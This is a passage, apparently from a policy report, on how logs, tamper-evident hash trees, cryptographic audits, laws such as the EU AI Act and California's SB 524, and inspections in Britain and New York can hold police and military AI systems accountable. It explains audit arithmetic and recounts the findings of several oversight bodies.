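For the same 1,000 matches, the quick check lets through three times as many errors as the slower one. If the army uses the time it saves to review more matches, the same staff working the same hours let through 45 times as many. The reviewer will also reject some correct matches. If she rejects 4% of the 950 correct ones in the first 1,000, she loses 38, which is more than the 20 errors she catches when she spends 20 seconds on each match. In policing, rejecting a correct match could mean missing a burglar, which most people would consider less serious than arresting an innocent person.

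An army or police force could replace these invented figures with its own by slipping matches it knows to be wrong into an ordinary shift and counting how many the operators catch at different speeds. It would not act on any planted matches that the operators approved.

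## Logs that let a decision be reconstructed

Planted matches would show the army how many errors its operators usually miss, but not why this operator approved the electrician's photograph. For that, an investigator would need a log that the system made automatically at the time, recording what the software received, what it produced and what each person did. The log should let an outsider rerun the search and see what the operator saw.

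### A record of one face search

The table shows what a police force could record about its search for the burglar on the doorbell camera. The details are fictional.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 14 March, 09:12. Officer 2210, burglary 4471. Reason: "identify man at front door" |
| Original image | Doorbell still from 13 March, 02:41, stored unaltered |
| Edits | Operator 0387 cropped the image to the face and raised the brightness by 30%. Edited copy stored |
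| Database | Custody photographs as they stood on 14 March at 09:00 |
| Algorithm | Version 7.2, threshold 0.80 |
| Candidates and scores | A 0.91, B 0.88, C 0.84, D 0.81 |
| First review | Operator 0387 viewed the list for 3 min 40 s and chose B. Reason: "scar through left eyebrow" |
| Second review | Operator 0412, who could not see the first decision, viewed the list for 1 min 15 s and chose B, "unsure" |
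| Passed on | 14 March, 10:05. Officer 2210 received B's name, marked as intelligence |
| Action | 16 March, 07:30. Officer 2210 arrested B. Other evidence at that time: advertisement of 15 March offering the stolen laptop from B's address |

A defence lawyer reading this record would notice that A scored higher than B. The operator may have had a good reason to pass over A, such as A being in prison that night, but she did not write one down. If the force had kept only the name it acted on, the lawyer would not know that A was on the list.

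Brightening a dark image can make a shadow look like a scar. If the log keeps both the original and the edited image, an expert could compare them and repeat the search with the original. Repeating the search would require the same algorithm, threshold and photographs, but the police regularly add photographs to the database and delete others. Recording the algorithm's version number is of little use if the vendor has since deleted that version.

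A match alone should not lead to an arrest, so it matters when the officer learned of the other evidence. Here he knew about the laptop a day before he arrested B. If he had found it in B's home afterwards, it could not have justified the arrest, but someone reading an undated file might think it had.

Viewing times are weaker evidence, since the operator may have had the list open while she talked to a colleague. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can carefully compare four faces in five seconds.

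The force should also log searches that produce no leads and candidates that operators reject. Otherwise an auditor could not work out how often operators overrule the software, or whether they do so more often for some groups. These records contain the faces of people whom nobody suspects, such as C and D, so the force should restrict access to them. These requirements are demanding for the police, who in both England and New York have failed to keep even basic records of some searches.

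### What a targeting record adds

A record of the electrician's death would need the same items and, above all, the source and date of each piece of intelligence behind the strike. Suppose the commander relied on the face match and on an analyst's report that the militia leader was living in the house. If the analyst wrote that report after seeing an earlier match by the same software, the commander had only one source but thought he had two. An investigator could discover this only if the report listed its sources.

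The record should include the date of each piece of evidence, because people move and buildings change use. The photograph of the militia leader may have been ten years old, and a building that fighters used two years ago may now be a clinic. The record should also link to information that counts against a strike. Before the strike at Minab in Iran, for example, an analyst's note was not linked to the target.

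An investigator would also want to know which list of protected sites the staff had checked, how many civilian deaths they expected, who gave legal advice, when someone last observed the target and what the army learned after the strike. The log should also record what the operator's screen showed, because the operator may not have seen a warning that appeared only after opening a menu.

A log that records only the operator's actions can make the moral crumple zone worse. It would record the length of her eight-second review to the nearest tenth of a second but omit the commander's target of 150 reviews and the two reports of wrong matches. The army should therefore link each approval to the length of the shift, the number of earlier reviews, the target in force and any open error reports.

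### How a hash tree exposes a changed entry

An agency under investigation may want to change its log, and its administrators usually can. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a method for detecting such changes even if the organisation keeping the log is dishonest. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

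Suppose the log has eight entries. The system builds a tree of hashes above them:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives two.
4. It joins the last two and hashes them, which gives the top hash.

Entry 6 is the operator's approval of the electrician's match. After the strike, someone changes her viewing time from 8 seconds to 80.

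| Level | Hashes that stay the same | Hashes that change |
|---|---|---|
| Top | None | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4 | 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 7–8 | 5–6 |
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 |

Four of the 15 hashes change, including the top one. An administrator who can alter the entry can also recalculate these four hashes, so the tree will still look consistent. But if an inspector outside the army received the original top hash before the strike, she can see that it differs from the new one. The administrator cannot alter her copy, and he has no practical way to write a false entry that produces the old hash.

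The inspector can check entry 6 without the whole log. The army sends her the entry and the hashes for entry 5, entries 7–8 and entries 1–4. She hashes entry 6 herself, combines the result with the hash for entry 5, then combines that with the hash for 7–8 and finally with the hash for 1–4. If the result equals her top hash, the entry is genuine.

Each additional hash in such a proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so three hashes are enough for eight entries and 20 are enough for more than a million. Crosby and Wallach built a prototype that proved an entry's place in a log of 80 million events with about three kilobytes of data. An older design, which chains each entry to the one before, might need 800 megabytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could log a year of British face searches (about 300,000) in less than three minutes.

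A log's top hash also changes legitimately whenever an entry is added. Suppose the inspector received the top hash when the log had four entries. When it has eight, the army sends her the hash for entries 5–8 and the new top hash. She combines her old hash with the one for entries 5–8. If the result matches the new top hash, she knows that nobody has changed the first four entries, even though she has never seen them.

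A dishonest army might keep two versions of the log and show one to the inspector and the other to a court. Crosby and Wallach therefore want the people who hold top hashes to compare them, or the army to publish each one. They also require frequent checks. The inspector can check a random sample of top hashes, as long as the army can't predict which ones she will skip.

Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that their method detects tampering but does not prevent it, and that it cannot keep bad data out of a log. If the operator's viewing time was wrong when first recorded, the tree will preserve the error. A hash also cannot restore a deleted entry, so somebody needs to keep a backup. An administrator can also change an entry undetected before the top hash covering it is sent outside the organization, which is a reason to send top hashes out at once rather than every month.

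### How outsiders can check secret uses

Police can't publish the record of a face search while the suspect is still at large, but they can publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The force hashes the record together with a long random number and publishes the result. Without the random number, a suspect could guess the record's wording and hash each guess until one matched. When the force later releases the record and the number, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash to confirm that the record hasn't changed since the hash was made.

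Some records can never become public, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) shows how an agency can still prove that it followed a rule. The method combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, a police force could prove that all the searches it committed to in March used a threshold of at least 0.80 and had a second reviewer, while keeping every face and name secret.

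Kroll and colleagues want agencies to show procedural regularity, which means announcing a rule in advance and applying it consistently in every case. A force that consistently applied a discriminatory threshold would pass this test. Kroll and colleagues see procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, since an investigator first needs to know which rule the force actually used. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, which summarises a talk on the method, adds that the logs preserve evidence for later review.

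The same technique could help when a vendor refuses to disclose its algorithm. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023), in an article on zero-knowledge proofs in legal disputes, warn that litigation can be too expensive for the people who most need it. A vendor could instead prove that the scores in B's case came from the algorithm an independent laboratory had tested. The defence would still need to know how accurate the algorithm was in those tests.

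American courts have a similar problem with electronic surveillance. Judges often seal their orders, and technology companies may not tell customers that the police have requested their data. In Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, the proposed solution is a system called AUDIT, built around a public ledger. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A judge who issues a secret order publishes a commitment to it.
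2. The police publish a commitment to the request they send to the company, and the company publishes one to its response.
3. Each of them uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that its action is consistent with the others, for instance that the police did not request more than the order allowed.
4. The courts jointly calculate totals, such as the number of orders in a year, without showing one another the individual cases.

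The public knows that an order exists even if it stays sealed, and can check that it is the original if a judge later unseals it. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* described the system as a proof of concept in 2018, when the researchers were looking for judges to help develop a prototype.

Checking whether separate parties' records agree would be useful for police AI. If a vendor runs the face-search software on its own servers, both the vendor and the police force could publish commitments to each search. If the force left an embarrassing search out of its log, that log would have one fewer entry than the vendor's. This would not help if the two agreed to leave the search out.

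Armies may keep even their rules secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose public audits that reveal neither the records nor the rules. An army could prove that every strike stayed within its secret limit on expected civilian deaths. But the public could not judge whether the limit was acceptable, and the proof would be valid whatever numbers the staff had entered. A court or parliamentary committee would still have to read the rule and some of the underlying records.

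### Replaying a language model

A face-matching program will usually give the same scores if it compares the same images with the same settings, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It writes a short piece of text at a time by calculating how likely each possible next piece is and usually picking one partly at random. An engineer can turn this randomness off, but small differences may remain because a server can round its calculations differently when it is busy. The vendor may also have updated the model without changing the product's name.

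The agency must store the model's output itself, along with everything the model received, including its standing instructions, the officer's request, the case documents and any search results. If the model acts as an agent, the log should record each action it took. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is worth keeping, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

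Suppose a police summary states that a suspect admitted being at the scene, but the recording of his interview contains no such admission. Investigators see from the log that the model, rather than the officer, wrote the sentence. They then run the same request 100 times. If the false admission appears in 30 runs, the fault is common and the force should check other summaries.

If the mistake appears in none of 100 runs, it may still be common enough to matter. A model that adds a false admission 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a 1% rate would put false admissions into about 1,000 of every 100,000 summaries.

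Investigators can also change one part of the request at a time. If the false admission appears in 30 of 100 runs that include the suspect's previous convictions and in 5 of 100 runs that omit them, the convictions probably influenced the model. This would be a good reason to leave them out of future requests, though it could not prove what caused the error in the original summary.

All of this depends on access to the old model. Vendors withdraw models from their servers, so the agency's contract should require the vendor to keep each version for as long as a case could be reopened. The vendor could also publish a hash of the model when the agency starts to use it, so investigators could check that they had received the right one. The software in the electrician's case retrains every week, so the vendor would have to store 52 versions a year.

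### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many police systems as high-risk and requires them to keep logs. Under Article 12, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must at least be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

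This minimum is much less than the sample record above. It leaves out the threshold, the scores, the rejected candidates, any edits to the image, the version of the algorithm and the time each reviewer spent. It also leaves out images that produced no match, so a European force that finds as few matches as Police Scotland could meet the minimum without logging the images from most of its searches. Article 12 also has a general requirement to log events that help identify risks, which a regulator might interpret as requiring more.

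Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months may be too short. The ICO learned of the bias in the British police database's algorithm only after about a year, and by then a force that kept its logs for just six months could have deleted the relevant ones.

The same article has special rules for searching stored footage for a suspect or convicted person. Police must ask a judge or an administrative authority for authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, an exemption that would probably cover the doorbell search. Whether or not they need authorisation, they must record the search in the police file and may not rely on the match alone for a decision that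 harms someone legally. Regulators can ask to see the record and must receive an annual report, but police may withhold sensitive operational data from both.

If the authority refuses authorisation, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. This protects the person they searched for, but could remove evidence of how the unlawful search came about. A hash tree would help a little, because the police could delete an entry's contents but keep its hash, so outsiders could still verify the rest of the log.

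Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. One of them can be the operator, according to a recital reproduced by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. If national or EU law considers the second check disproportionate, it can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

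These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model get the same extension. A police force that keeps its old algorithm can therefore avoid the new duties for longer than one that switches to a substantially better version.

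The EU AI Act's rules on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025. They ban police from using it in public places except for three purposes, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* analyses. A judge or an independent authority must expressly authorise each use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours.

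Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* explains that the Act does not cover British police forces, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act would not require an army to log the electrician's match, but it would apply to an EU police force using the same matching software.

### Draft One and California's law on AI-written reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American police wear, also sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The officer then edits the draft and signs it. Axon designed Draft One not to save the original draft. One of Axon's managers explained that storing drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

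Suppose a camera records an officer shouting "stop resisting", and an AI program drafting the police report writes that the man resisted arrest. If the video later shows that he did not, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can check that claim unless the program's draft was kept. The digital rights group EFF called this kind of technology "deliberately built to obscure" which parts of a report came from AI. An officer can testify about what she meant in her own draft, but a program cannot testify. This weakens the possible defence that police do not keep every rough draft an officer writes by hand.

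California responded with Senate Bill 524, which the state's public defenders sponsored. The State Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 17 in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), and the law has applied since January 2026. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written wholly or partly by AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

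In the example, a lawyer could compare the draft with the report and see that the program wrote the false sentence and the officer left it in. Because she signed the report, she could not easily blame the software. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This seems fair, since otherwise a lawyer could accuse her of changing her story when she had only corrected the program's mistake.

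The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced by Senator Jesse Arreguín, would have required agencies to keep every draft. A lawyer who has only the first draft and the final report can see what changed, but not when, or whether the officer made a change after talking to a supervisor. The Assembly also narrowed the audit trail. The final law does not require agencies to record the model's version or its instructions, or to make the stored draft tamper-evident.

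California's law defines AI narrowly, as systems that draft reports from camera recordings or rework an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. But its retention rule is stricter than the EU's, because police must keep the draft for as long as they keep the report.

### Motives, workarounds and unread logs

Logs record the reason that someone typed, which may not be the real one. An operator who logs a scar as the reason for choosing a match may have chosen the man because he looked nervous in his custody photograph, and noticed the scar afterwards. A commander's log could show a quota of 150 reviews without showing whether the commander set it to protect troops or to impress a general. Patterns in the logs sometimes help, for instance if an officer repeatedly searches for his former wife, but investigators usually need interviews and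 private messages to establish a motive.

A log also misses whatever happens outside the system. An officer can use his own phone to photograph a doorbell-camera image on his screen and upload it to a public face-search website. An analyst can pass on a doubtful target by word of mouth. An agency can configure its software to log each search before showing results, but this only covers people who use the software. Strict logging might push some users towards other channels, so an investigator should compare the log with phone records, radio traffic and the officer's own notes.

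Finally, somebody has to read the logs. According to Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, a summary of a research talk, reviews of real automated decisions happen "only rarely, if at all". The workload is only part of the reason. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 British face searches in a year, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 full-time staff. Software could reduce the work by picking out searches with very short viewing times or no other evidence before the arrest.

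People in charge may also prefer not to know what a log contains. The commander in the electrician's case could have found the eight-second approvals in the log on any morning before the strike, so a prosecutor could argue that he should have known about them. But if he never opened the log, he could still deny that he knew. The system should therefore record who opens the log and send warning signs directly to the commander.

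## Inspections and released records of police AI

Each police force in England and Wales is supposed to appoint an auditor to check 1% of its face-search records. The home secretary commissioned an inspection of these searches from HMICFRS, which published its findings in November 2026. Inspectors had visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency that spring, and they used figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council to see how many forces followed the audit rule. LBC gives the results:

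| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Checked more than 1% of its files | 10 |
| Checked the required number | 2 |
| Had an auditor who could not open the Police National Database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The rows add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so the Council seems to have counted each force once. Twelve forces did at least the minimum. Some of the 22 forces in the last row may have checked files without sending in the form, but the Council could not know whether they had.

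### Investigators who took a match as proof

Experienced investigators generally knew that they had to corroborate a match, but some junior colleagues did not know that a match is only intelligence. Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately as a result.

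At the same time the Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users, which 779 people answered, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. With so few replies, these percentages are rough. If people who answer a survey on facial recognition tend to know more about it than those who ignore it, the true figures are worse. Most of the training is for database operators, so the investigating officers who receive a name from them have probably had less.

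Forces generally could not show that the facial recognition searches had improved their results. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate itself had earlier urged them to search more. By then, the annual number of searches had already grown more than tenfold since 2019.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted the results of 4,006 searches that Police Scotland made in 2023–24. Leads came from 57 of the 3,813 searches of the Police National Database (1.5%) and 24 of the 193 searches of a separate database of child abuse images (12%). These figures count only leads, so the software may also have returned faces that operators rejected. A 1.5% yield could be worthwhile if each search takes a few minutes, but Police Scotland collected no data on effectiveness.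 Its staff told the reviewers that the searches were useful.

HMICFRS also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted but that still came up in searches. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, including some of people who were never convicted. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, writes in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that 170 months have passed since the High Court gave the Metropolitan Police "months rather than years" to revise its policy on keeping such images.

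Most of the 16 recommendations have deadlines in 2027. Every force should have a written policy by the middle of that year, and the Council should decide by the end of it what data forces must collect to judge whether the searches work. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who speaks for the Council on the database, replied that the police were already working on the areas the recommendations cover. Inspectors described the record-keeping as inconsistent. The campaign group Big Brother Watch went further, saying that police "aren't even logging" their use of the technology. The inspectors' description seems fairer, since some forces do keep good records. The inspectors also praised the software that West Yorkshire Police use to manage and analyse their searches.

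### What a 1% audit can find

Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests each in the year to March 2026. A 1% audit at a force of that size means checking about 250 files. If the auditor picks them at random and 1% of all the searches are misuses, such as an officer looking up a neighbour, the chance that all 250 are proper is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The auditor therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one misuse.

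If only 0.1% of searches are misuses, the chance of finding at least one drops to 22% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰), even though the force would still have 25 misuses a year.

| Searches in the year | Files checked | Share that are misuses | Number of misuses | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 250 | 1% | 250 | 92% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 25 | 22% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 0.1% | 25 | 92% |
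| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 | 10% |

The last row matters because several forces made fewer than 1,000 requests in the year. Checking a fixed percentage of files would give them almost no chance of catching anything, so a small force would need to check a much larger share.

An auditor who finds no misuse in 250 files can be 95% confident only that the misuse rate is below about 1.2%, which at a large force could still mean up to 300 misuses a year. That limit holds only if she recognises every misuse in the files she checks. She may miss some, because an officer who looks up a neighbour can enter the number of a real burglary as the reason. If 1% of files involve misuse, her chance of finding at least one is 92% if she recognises every case, but 71% if she recognises only half.

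Checking 250 files a year at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 hours, or roughly a week, so the workload hardly explains why seven forces had no auditor.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) checks whether a force handles personal data lawfully rather than whether its facial recognition matches are correct. It published the results of its five audits between August 2025 and August 2026. The first covered South Wales and Gwent police together, and the ICO agreed its scope with the two forces, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO (2025) said it was choosing forces that had adopted facial recognition early. Forces that are only now buying cameras have had less time to write rules, so the audits may make the police as a whole look better than they are.

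The ICO found that forces had generally documented a lawful basis for using facial recognition and were careful not to use more data than they needed in live deployments. Their records were weaker, and they urgently needed improvements, including tracking where personal information came from and who received it, and checking that the systems were accurate. Forces did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches, even though the police have searched the national database by face for more than a decade. Live cameras attract protests and press coverage, which may have made forces more careful with them.

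Greater Manchester Police did worst. The ICO found "limited" assurance that its retrospective searches complied with the law, because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update. The force ran 5,290 face searches on that database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish review's comparison of forces. Sampson notes that the ICO also found that one force kept custody images for too long when the people in them had not been charged or convicted, and that facial recognition was not always a regular item at meetings where senior officers might have noticed such problems.

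The last of the ICO's audits, published in November 2026, covered the Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 29 recommendations, including 18 on retrospective searches, three of them urgent. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from the management of these searches, and the ICO could not confirm that investigators were deleting the images they searched with on time. The Met's information asset register did not list the Police National Database separately, though the force had run 31,078 facial recognition searches on it in 2023–24.

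Despite the urgent recommendations, the ICO rated both live and retrospective use as "reasonable", the second highest of its four grades. The grade means that the force's procedures support compliance with data protection law but could be improved. It does not measure how often operators pick the wrong face.

### New York's inspector general

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has an inspector general outside the department, in the city's Department of Investigation. The inspector general's office began its review of facial recognition after a Legal Aid Society complaint, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), alleged that officers avoided the department's rules by asking other agencies to run searches for them. In one case, an investigator had a Fire Department official look up a pro-Palestinian demonstrator in Clearview AI, a commercial system that searches photos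 gathered from the internet. A judge later found that this clearly broke NYPD policy.

The office published its findings on 17 November 2026. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the department's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Another unit, the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, had 98 requests for outside searches approved between October 2023 and October 2025, all of which went to Customs and Border Protection, a federal agency.

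The approvals did not follow the policy then in force, and the log contained no refusals and few reasons for approval. The inspector general therefore had little way to tell whether approvers had considered each request carefully or agreed to everything. There were 98 requests in two years, about one a week, and all of them may have deserved approval. The inspectors also could not say which federal databases the agency had searched, so they could not rule out searches of immigration records or commercial databases.

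NYPD policy requires a colleague to check each candidate and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives the name. About 33% of the searches that the Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. These searches did not necessarily violate the policy, because the department's written rules were ambiguous about when approval was necessary and some searches may have produced no candidate to approve. Some units also failed to document the colleague's check, so inspectors could not verify whether it had happened.

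The software also let officers alter images more than the rules allowed. One product had a paintbrush tool, and officers could export a photograph and edit it elsewhere. Officials admitted some former investigators had edited images extensively but said current staff do not.

The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the NYPD "largely" complies with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act. That city law requires the department to publish policies on how it uses surveillance technology, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A department can publish an adequate policy and still ignore it. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), also fell short in one respect, because it named the vendors but not the products.

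The review made 17 recommendations, including formal authorisation and auditable records for searches through outside agencies. The NYPD said it was studying them and had already moved the Intelligence Division's requests into a central case system.

### How the National Physical Laboratory tested for bias

The New York inspectors found that the NYPD had no routine for reading new federal tests of the algorithms it uses, even though a vendor's update can change an algorithm's accuracy for different groups. In Britain, the Home Office and the police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the Cognitec algorithm used in the Police National Database.

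A face-search algorithm can miss a person whose photograph is in the database, or it can return other people's faces when the person is not in it. Testers measure the first error by searching for people they know are in the database, and the second by searching for people they know are not, since any face returned is then a mistake.

On the first measure, the government's *Summary* reports that, at the setting the police used, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the database. This is consistent with the low yield in Scotland, because many people the police search for have no custody photograph. The Scottish review also cited low-quality images as a cause.

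The second measure revealed the bias. At one of the lower thresholds in the test, the laboratory's full report gives these false positive rates, meaning the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one wrong face:

| Person searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

If the police searched for 10,000 white people and 10,000 Black women, none of them in the database, the software would return a wrong face for about four of the white people and about 990 of the Black women. The wrong faces probably belong mostly to people who resemble the person in the image, so other Black women would bear most of the risk of a police visit.

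The higher threshold that the police briefly used in November 2024 produced fewer false matches but also fewer correct ones. Wilding and Boffey reported that it cut the share of searches with any potential match from 56% to 14%, which helps explain why the forces objected. But some of the lost matches were the false ones that the higher threshold was meant to remove. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

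The Home Office says that an operator and an investigating officer must both examine any match, and that the police are confident this protects the public from the bias. The experiments on face matching give some reason to doubt this, because a computer's label changed how much resemblance volunteers required to call two faces a match. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. It says the algorithm can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The police were still testing it in November 2026.

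Essex Police's own assessment of its live facial recognition reported one false match in 383,000 scans. A single false match is too few to compare groups, and the figure does not include wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* attributes the pause to a University of Cambridge study that found racial bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that, after further academic tests, the force revised its procedures and said it was ready to start again.

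### Number-plate searches in released logs

Journalists and campaigners have done some of this checking, using logs from Flock Safety, an American company with 120,000 number-plate cameras. A police force that uses Flock can search cameras belonging to forces in other states, and Flock logs each search with the officer's stated reason. Other forces in the network can see that entry in their own logs, so a public records request to one force may reveal what officers in another were doing.

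Infobae's *Agentes del NYPD utilizaron las cámaras Flock para rastrear vehículos* (2026) describes how New Yorkers learned that their police had used Flock without a contract. The finding came from an analysis by two campaign groups, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and LatinoJustice, which the New York Times confirmed. At least two dozen NYPD officers made 1,710 searches between March 2023 and December 2025, using a free trial that Flock's salespeople had offered them directly. For nearly 1,000 of the searches, officers gave a vague reason, such as "investigation", or none, including at least 16 where they left the field blank.

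The NYPD said it had no evidence that officers had searched for any purpose other than investigation, mainly tracing stolen cars and vehicles in hit-and-run cases. An entry with only "investigation" as the reason does not prove misuse, but it cannot support the department's claim either. The department admitted that it did not know who had first approved the access, and said the officers had broken no rule in force at the time. Since June 2026, supervisors have needed the first deputy commissioner's approval before meeting vendors.

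Giving a more specific reason for a search can cause more trouble for the police. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman and recorded that the reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Police records made public later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus. Some of the cameras were in Illinois, where the law forbids police to share plate data for such a purpose, and state officials began an audit. The search would probably have attracted no attention if the officer had typed "missing person", and officers who read about the case may have learned to give less detail.

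### Use outside the official systems

The New York searches became known because Flock had kept a record of them. The Metropolitan Police's use of Auror, a platform where shops share reports and footage of suspected thieves, left less to examine. ITPro's *ICO reprimands Metropolitan Police over use of shadow IT* reports that Auror uses facial recognition, number-plate recognition and AI. The force had never approved it, but staff opened about 500 accounts and actively used 375 of them for police work between March 2023 and September 2024.

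In an enforcement notice of September 2026, the ICO found that Met staff had uploaded information on 179 people, three of them under 18, to a software platform in the first nine months of 2024. The case concerned the use of this personal data, not face matching. According to Professional Security's *Data protection watchdog reprimands Met*, the force could not provide an audit trail showing who had done what. The ICO ordered the Met to improve how it identifies and approves outside software, and to test its controls regularly. By then the Met had suspended the platform and reintroduced it with a contract, staff training and a data protection assessment.

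An auditor would have to look beyond the force's own search log to find searches made on Auror or run by a firefighter as a favour. Other places to look include vendors' account lists, expense claims and the department's internet traffic. Asking detectives how they got a name in solved cases might also reveal some of these searches.

### Whether anyone was harmed

HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Inspectors would have needed to follow a large number of matches through to arrest, charge or release, and many forces did not keep the information needed to do this. The ICO says it is monitoring cases in which an incorrect match has harmed someone.

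Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections and released records. The Scottish review found that neither Police Scotland nor the Biometrics Commissioner had received any complaints about these searches by January 2025. That may partly reflect good practice, since the reviewers considered the searches lawful and ethical. But people whose faces appear on an operator's list will usually never hear of it, so they have no reason to complain. Defence lawyers are better placed to notice problems. New York's Legal Aid Society told The Chief that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, though it would know mainly about its own clients.

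### What agencies did with the findings

In 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission reviewed a programme that gave people points for their criminal records and listed the highest scorers as "chronic offenders". The inspector general found that 44% of the people on the list had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. The review also covered PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, but the inspector general could not judge whether it worked because the data on how long officers spent in the predicted areas were unreliable. The police ended the points programme within weeks and dropped PredPol a year later, citing budget pressures from the pandemic for the PredPol decision.

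Chicago's inspector general examined ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, in 2021. Of 50,176 alerts over 17 months, 4,556 (9.1%) led officers to evidence of a gun crime. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since a gunman can drive away without leaving evidence. The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the number of past alerts in an area to justify stopping someone, so an alert could contribute to a stop on a later day when nobody had fired a gun. Chicago kept the system until September 2024, when a new mayor who had campaigned against it let the contract end.

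In 2022, the NYPD's inspector general made recommendations on altered images and audits, but the department rejected them. The City Council then made similar rules compulsory in a 2025 law, which requires the police to keep both the original and the altered photograph, record the changes and audit facial recognition every year.

Follow-up also takes staff. In May 2026, Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* reported that the inspector general's office had 10 employees, down from 37 in 2017, and five open investigations, compared with about two dozen in the past. Police1's *N.Y. mayor orders NYPD to review use of force policy* reported that the mayor later promised another $2.6 million, enough to triple the staff who oversee misconduct investigations.

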